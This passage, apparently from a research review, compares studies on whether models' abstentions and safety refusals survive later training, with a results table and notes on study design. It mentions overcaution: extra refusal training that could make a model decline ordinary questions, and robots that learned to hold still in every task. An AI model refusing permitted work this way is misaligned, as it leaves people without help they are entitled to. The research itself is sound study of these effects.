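| Shi and colleagues | Fixed phrase | Correct answers | Never right | Nearly disappeared |
| Shi and colleagues, with mixture | Fixed phrase | Correct answers and correct abstentions | Right for 10% of problems | High in three of four models |
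| Kirichenko and colleagues, last stage | Free text | Responses that a program can check | Not a target | Fell |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Free text | Correct responses and short reasoning | Right for about 60% of questions | Rose |
| Hahm and colleagues | Free text | Imitating harmless work | No demonstrations | Fell in six of eight comparisons |
| Kang and colleagues | Refusals within demonstrated runs | Completing ordinary tasks | No reward | Harm avoidance fell by 2 points |

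The reward and the data explain more of this pattern than how a model declines. Software could easily detect and reward Shi and colleagues' fixed phrase, but the phrase still became less common when it wasn't rewarded. It became common again in three models once some of the training problems called for it. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because only the mix of training problems changed.

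Training on one kind of declining may also help to preserve another. When Son and colleagues taught models abstention first and safety refusals second, the models kept both and most of their general ability. Models taught in the reverse order still refused harmful requests at a high rate, but they gave fewer correct answers and did worse on general tests. If both kinds share a step that triggers declining, later training on either could reinforce that step. Too much such training could make the model decline ordinary questions, much as robots learned to hold still in every task when SAFI's training left out the permitted ones.

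None of these studies changes only how declining is represented, so they cannot show whether an abstain action lasts longer than a written refusal, or whether either lasts longer than a null output. The studies differ in model, task, reward and measure, and all of them record declining as text. To isolate the effect of representation, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same examples and rewards, with one copy declining through a special token or tool, another in prose and a third with a null output, and then give all three the same further training.

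These studies also mostly compared refusal with abilities that the later training was improving, such as mathematics or web navigation, rather than with another skill that it left out. The falling refusal rates could therefore be ordinary forgetting.
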